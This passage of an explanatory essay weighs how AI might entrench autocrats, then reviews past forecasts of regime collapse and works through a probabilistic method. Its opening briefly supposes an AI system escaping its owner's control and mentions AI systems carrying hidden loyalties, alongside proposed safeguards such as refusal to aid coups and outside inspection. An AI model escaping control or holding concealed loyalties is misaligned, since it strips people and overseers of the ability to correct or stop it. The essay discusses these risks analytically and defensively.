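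This might discourage a cautious dictator, but it is not much comfort to anyone else. A system that escaped its owner's control would not necessarily return power to voters, and it would be much harder to stop if the ruler had removed every human check in order to use it. Disobedience helps the public only if developers deliberately build it in, for example by training military AI to refuse unlawful orders.

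The technology may also spread to people who oppose the ruler. Von Knebel cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades, in which case rulers might again have to appease the public. Cheap drones have already helped rebels in Myanmar. But a government can usually buy more drones than its citizens can, and a small gang can use the same weapons to threaten an elected government.

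*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a more peaceful source of leverage. The state would give each citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power that only they could activate or rent out. Citizens could then withhold computing power as workers can now withhold labour. A ruler with a loyal automated army could confiscate the keys or the data centres, so the proposal would work best at preventing anyone from acquiring such an army.

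Elected governments can also restrict the technology directly. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems should refuse to help with coups, that outside experts should inspect them for hidden loyalties, and that no single person or company should have sole access to the most powerful ones. An army could also use systems from several suppliers, so that one compromised program would not control every weapon. These measures would not restrain a dictator who already had a loyal automated army, and an elected president planning to stay in power might block them.

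*Position* argues that governments should introduce taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory leads to the same conclusion, because it holds that people can get binding promises only while they still have something to bargain with. Norway set up its oil fund in 1990, when its voters could still remove a government that misused the money.

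## How good are forecasts of regime collapse, and how should one be made now?

Forecasts of regime collapse are fairly good at identifying the countries most at risk in the next year or two, but poor at dating the end of a particular regime a decade or more ahead. The best-known long-range forecasts of the past forty years were wrong in both directions. One writer thought communism would probably outlast democracy, and two others expected Communist Party rule in China to have ended by now.

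### Revel's "brief parenthesis"

The French journalist Jean-François Revel published *How Democracies Perish* in French in 1983 and in English the next year. The historian Amanda Foreman quotes him as writing that democracy might turn out to be "a historical accident, a brief parenthesis that is closing before our eyes". Time's *France* reported that he thought democracy was highly unlikely to survive and expected the matter to be decided before the end of the century. Instead, the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

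Like the argument from past collapses, Revel's reasoning extrapolated from history, but he expected the democracies to lose. He thought that since 1917 Western successes, such as the Berlin airlift, had only delayed communist expansion, while communist gains, such as control of Eastern Europe, had been permanent, and he expected this pattern to continue. But the gains in Eastern Europe lasted only as long as Moscow was willing to send troops to defend them.

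He did see that the Soviet economy was failing. According to The New York Review of Books, he thought the system was doomed but would probably destroy the democracies first. He was wrong about which side would collapse. The magazine's reviewer reasonably objected in January 1985 that outsiders could only guess how the Kremlin made decisions. But the reviewer also guessed that Moscow would sooner have sent troops into Poland than accept its independence. Less than five years later, Poland had a non-communist prime minister, and Soviet troops did not intervene.

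Plenty of people predicted the end of the Soviet Union, but hardly any of them got the date right. Churchill forecast its fall as early as 1920. The dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in 1970 whether it would survive until 1984, and was only seven years out. Zbigniew Brzezinski, later the American national security adviser, argued in his 1950 master's thesis that it would break up along national lines. But by 1976, fifteen years before the breakup, he expected Soviet politics to take several generations to change.

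Walters and Howard (2014), in *Explaining the Unexpected*, found that the uprisings of 1989 and 2011 both surprised political scientists. They don't think scholars can be expected to predict revolutions, which fits Kuran's account of hidden opposition. But they fault trends in the discipline for leaving scholars badly prepared even to explain what had happened.

### Two forecasts for China

In 1996 the economist Henry Rowen predicted in *The National Interest* that China would become a democracy around 2015. In a shorter version from the Hoover Institution, he reasoned that if China kept growing quickly, its income per head would reach about $7,000 by 2015, the level at which democracy had become stable everywhere. He expected China's freedom rating by then to be about the same as Taiwan's in 1984, and on the verge of rising much higher.

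Rowen's forecast for China changed over time. In *The Growth of Freedoms in China* (2001), he described it as a prediction that Freedom House would rate China at least "Partly Free" by 2015, a much weaker claim than democracy. After recalculating China's income, he moved the date to 2020, noting that it might seem to be slipping by a year every year. In *When will the Chinese people be free?* (2007), he returned to 2015 for "Partly Free" and added that China would be "Free" by 2025. Freedom House rated China "Not Free" in 2015, 2020 and 2025.

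Rowen was right about China's economy, which passed his income threshold well before 2020, but wrong about the political change he expected to follow. He pointed out that, excluding countries that got rich by exporting oil and other raw materials, all 31 countries with incomes above $7,500 in 1998 were at least partly free. Given 31 successes in 31 cases, Laplace's rule gives a 97% chance that the next such country will be too. But many of the 31 were neighbours or allies that had become democracies together, so they provided much less evidence than 31 independent cases would. Rowen also relied partly on Przeworski's finding that democracies survive once they are rich, which doesn't mean that dictatorships fall when they get rich.

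Rowen's forecast was too early even by his own model. When *The Longest March* (2018) reran the model, it predicted democracy in China no earlier than 2030–35.

Gordon Chang, an American lawyer who had worked in China for almost twenty years, expected the Chinese regime to fall through failure instead of success. In October 2001 he wrote in *Chang's Reply* (Chang 2001) that collapse would come "within a decade and maybe within five years". His 2002 foreword to *The Coming Collapse of China* (Chang 2001) gives as reasons weak public finances, the shock of joining the World Trade Organization, a change of leaders and the economic effects of the September 11 attacks. He argued that the regime might cope with any one of these, but not with all of them at once.

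It coped with all of them. China's economy grew by about 10% a year over the next decade, helped by the trade that Chang had expected to wreck it. Hu Jintao became party leader in November 2002 without an open split, although Jiang Zemin kept command of the armed forces for two more years. On 29 December 2011, as his ten-year deadline approached, Chang published "The Coming Collapse of China: 2012 Edition", which postponed the predicted collapse by a year. American Diplomacy's *Is China Cracking Up?* (2015) found that he was still revising the date of the same prediction. The party was still in power in December 2026.

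Chang was right that several dangers together make collapse more likely, but they rarely make it certain. If each of his four problems had an independent 15% chance of bringing down the regime, the chance of at least one doing so would be 48% (1 − 0.85⁴).

A forecaster who knew nothing about China could have done better than Chang by using the average failure rate of autocratic regimes, 4.9% a year. That rate gives a 39% chance of collapse within ten years, and a 28% chance that a regime in power in 2001 would still be there 25 years later. Chang was too sure of his prediction, but it was reasonable to take it seriously, and its failure doesn't show that the party is permanent.

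This kind of error is common among experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that the experts did worse than simple rules for extending past trends. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, and the ones the media quoted most were less accurate than the others. Revel, Rowen and Chang each relied heavily on one big idea.

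### Models of the near future

Statistical models give every country a probability, which avoids dramatic claims. The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of researchers. Jack Goldstone and colleagues described it in a 2010 article, *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*.

Because instability rarely begins in any given country and year, the researchers compared each onset of instability with a few stable countries from the same year and looked for features that separated them. Four were enough: regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and official discrimination against minorities. Partial democracies with bitter factional divisions were at most risk. The model distinguished the countries that became unstable from the stable ones two years ahead with more than 80% accuracy.

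Even with that accuracy, most warnings will be false alarms, because new instability is rare. If instability is about to begin in five of 160 countries, a model that is right 80% of the time will flag four of them and 31 stable ones. The Task Force also defined instability as civil war, mass killing, state collapse or a sharp turn towards autocracy. A dictatorship that peacefully became a democracy would not count, so the model can't be used to answer Rowen's question.

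In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) tried to forecast, month by month, any change of leader that breaks a country's own rules, such as a coup, a revolt or an assassination. Their data covered up to 168 countries from March 2001 to March 2014 and included 45 such changes.

They used the same kind of model as Svolik, in which some countries are practically safe and the rest are at risk. Slow-changing factors such as national income mostly determine which group a country belongs to. For countries at risk, faster-changing factors such as protests and inflation affect the timing. They built seven models around different themes, including protest, finance and unrest spreading from nearby countries. They then combined the models, giving more weight to those that had predicted well and whose predictions differed from the others. The model of unrest spreading from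 nearby countries got 68% of the weight.

Beger and colleagues tested their models on later months that had not been used to build them. Eight of the 3,772 monthly observations included an irregular change. The combined model classified 99.2% of observations correctly, but predicting "no change" every time would have scored 99.8%. A more useful measure is the chance that the model ranks a random month with a change above a random month without one. A coin toss would score 50%, and the model scored 84%. When they set a cut-off for warnings, the model caught only about a quarter of the changes, and about half of its warnings came within six months of one.

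One of the seven was a rough copy of the Task Force's model. It was the worst of the seven at ranking months, scoring 73%, but it scored 92% when the researchers grouped the data by year. Poverty and political exclusion can help show which countries are in danger, but they change too slowly to show when.

The real forecasts covered April to September 2014. Ukraine came first with a 28% chance of an irregular change, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina (19%), Yemen (10%), Egypt (7%) and Thailand (6%). The top twenty probabilities add up to about 1.2, which implies roughly one irregular change among those countries. Thailand had one in May, when a court removed the prime minister and the army then seized power. The court ruled the day before the researchers delivered their report, but the forecasts used data only up to March. Burkina Faso was not in the top twenty, but protesters there drove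 out Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years, at the end of October, a month after the forecast period ended.

This is a respectable result, but a six-month forecast can't simply be extended to a longer period. If Ukraine's 28% risk applied to every six months of the next ten years, an irregular change would be practically certain, but the risk was that high because of the turmoil that spring. An irregular change also doesn't always end a regime. One of the 45, for example, is the resignation of Romania's prime minister under pressure from protests in 2012.

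More data does not necessarily improve forecasts. Treisman compared his fairly simple models of democratic failure with a machine-learning system by Morgan and colleagues, which used about 450 variables. Each produced lists of the twenty electoral and twenty liberal democracies most at risk in 2019–20. Treisman's lists included four of the seven electoral democracies that failed and all four liberal democracies that lost that status, while the machine-learning lists included three of each. However, there were only about 60 electoral and 40 liberal democracies, so random lists of twenty would have included two or three of the seven and about two of the four.

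His models also did better over short periods. On the ranking measure, they scored between 84% and 100% for the last five years of data. Simpler versions fitted to data up to 1999 scored 76% to 82% for the years from 2000 to 2018. Even these simpler versions had an advantage over a real forecaster, because he gave them each country's actual income for each of those years.

### Forecasts by crowds

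Forecasting platforms combine many people's judgements. Metaculus is an open website where volunteers give probabilities for future events. Good Judgment is a company that grew out of a forecasting tournament Tetlock helped run for American intelligence agencies. The tournament showed that some people are consistently good at forecasting, but most of its questions concerned the next year or less. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier research had declined towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

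Things that change slowly may be more predictable. In a 2023 study, Tetlock and colleagues scored experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997, which looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The end of a regime is probably more like a border change than the acquisition of nuclear weapons.

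A crowd's estimate of whether Xi Jinping will still lead China in two years is therefore worth using, and a forecaster can use it to check whether they have missed recent news. Nobody yet knows how well crowds answer fifty-year questions, because none of the platforms has existed long enough. The long-range estimates for democracy from Garfinkel, Caplan, Clare and Klimm are also untested, and they concern such different events that averaging them would make no sense.

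### How to make a forecast

A forecaster can still give a sensible long-range probability, as long as the estimate accounts for uncertainty about the failure rate. The example here uses an invented one-party state about 75 years old.

1. **Fix the unit and the horizon.** The question might be whether the regime, by the rules of Geddes and colleagues, will still exist in December 2076. Writing this down prevents "democratic" from turning into "Partly Free" later.
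2. **Choose at least two reference classes.** Autocratic regimes ended at 4.9% a year after 1946 and at about 4.1% between 2001 and 2017. Old regimes tend to be the durable ones, so the figure for this one should be lower.
3. **Set a failure rate.** A reasonable choice is 3% a year.
4. **Give some weight to a change in the rate.** Surveillance, automated force or something nobody has thought of may have made regimes like this one much safer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the true rate is now 0.5%, and a 70% chance that it is still 3%.

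The regime's chance of surviving *n* years is then

0.7 × 0.97ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.995ⁿ

| Years ahead | If the rate is 3% | If the rate is 0.5% | Weighted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 95% | 80% |
| 50 | 22% | 78% | 39% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 37% | 11% |
| 500 | about 1 in 4 million | 8% | 2.4% |

The possibility of a change in the failure rate raises a regime's chance of surviving ten years by only six percentage points, but it makes surviving 200 years about fifty times as likely. A regime with a 3% failure rate would almost certainly have collapsed by then, so the 200-year forecast depends almost entirely on the 30% chance that the rate is lower. Reducing that chance to 10% lowers the 200-year figure from 11% to 4%, but the ten-year figure only from 80% to 76%.

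The forecaster needs to calculate survival at each rate before averaging, because the regime is either fairly fragile or very durable and the forecaster doesn't know which. Averaging the rates first gives 2.25% a year, which fits neither possibility. The difference is small over ten years, but over 200 this method puts the chance of survival at 1% instead of 11%.

Technology could also have made regimes more fragile. If the weights are 60% on a 3% annual rate, 25% on 0.5% and 15% on 6%, the chance of lasting 50 years falls to 33%, and of lasting 200 years to 9%. The higher rate can't lower the long-range figure much, because a regime is already likely to fall within 200 years at 3%.

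The 11% also depends heavily on the assumption that a low rate would stay low for two centuries. If the rate went back to 3% after 50 years, perhaps because rebels learned to defeat the new technology, the chance of lasting 200 years would fall to 0.4%, though the 50-year forecast would still be 39%. Anyone who warns of a regime that lasts for centuries therefore has to explain why its advantage would last that long too.

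None of these figures is the chance that the country becomes a democracy. In the example, the regime has a 61% chance of ending within 50 years. If half of such endings lead to democracy, the chance that a democracy replaces it within that time is about 31%, and that democracy might not last.

### What should change the weights

The 30% is a judgement. A figure above one half would be hard to defend, because there is no clear evidence yet that digital repression keeps regimes in power longer, and every ruler needs soldiers and workers. But the ways digital repression might prolong a regime are too plausible to ignore.

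New evidence should change the weight on the lower rate according to how much more likely that evidence is under one rate than the other. The odds on the lower rate start at 30 to 70. An event that is twice as likely if the rate has fallen would raise them to 60 to 70, or a weight of 46%. The regime's own survival is weak evidence, because most regimes with a 3% rate also last ten years. Lasting another ten years would raise the weight only from 30% to 36%.

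Evidence about the causes of collapse can come sooner. The evidence on digital repression suggests some things to watch for, as do the ways von Knebel and others think AI could help autocrats.

| Observation | Weight on the lower rate |
|---|---|
| A government puts down mass protests mainly with autonomous weapons after its soldiers refuse to fire | Much higher |
| A general strike fails because machines keep the economy and the state's income going | Higher |
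| Over a decade, autocracies with more digital repression fall clearly less often than similar ones with less | Higher |
| A coup or uprising topples a rich autocracy whose surveillance was working well | Lower |
| Rebels regularly defeat governments with cheap autonomous weapons | Lower |
| Autocracies keep falling at about 4% a year through the 2030s, although most have adopted the new tools | Lower |

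Many events that make headlines should barely change the weights. An absence of protest may only mean that people are hiding their opposition. Iran's government survived the protests of January 2026 by methods it could have used forty years ago, so its survival is weak evidence about whether digital tools protect regimes. The fall of a poor regime with few such tools is equally weak evidence about regimes that have many.

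The quickest way to check the rate is to count how many regimes fall across many countries. Among forty regimes with advanced surveillance, about ten should fall within a decade if the rate is 3% a year, but only two if it is 0.5%. Because regimes tend to fall in waves, seeing only two fall would be weaker evidence for the lower rate than seeing ten fall would be against it.
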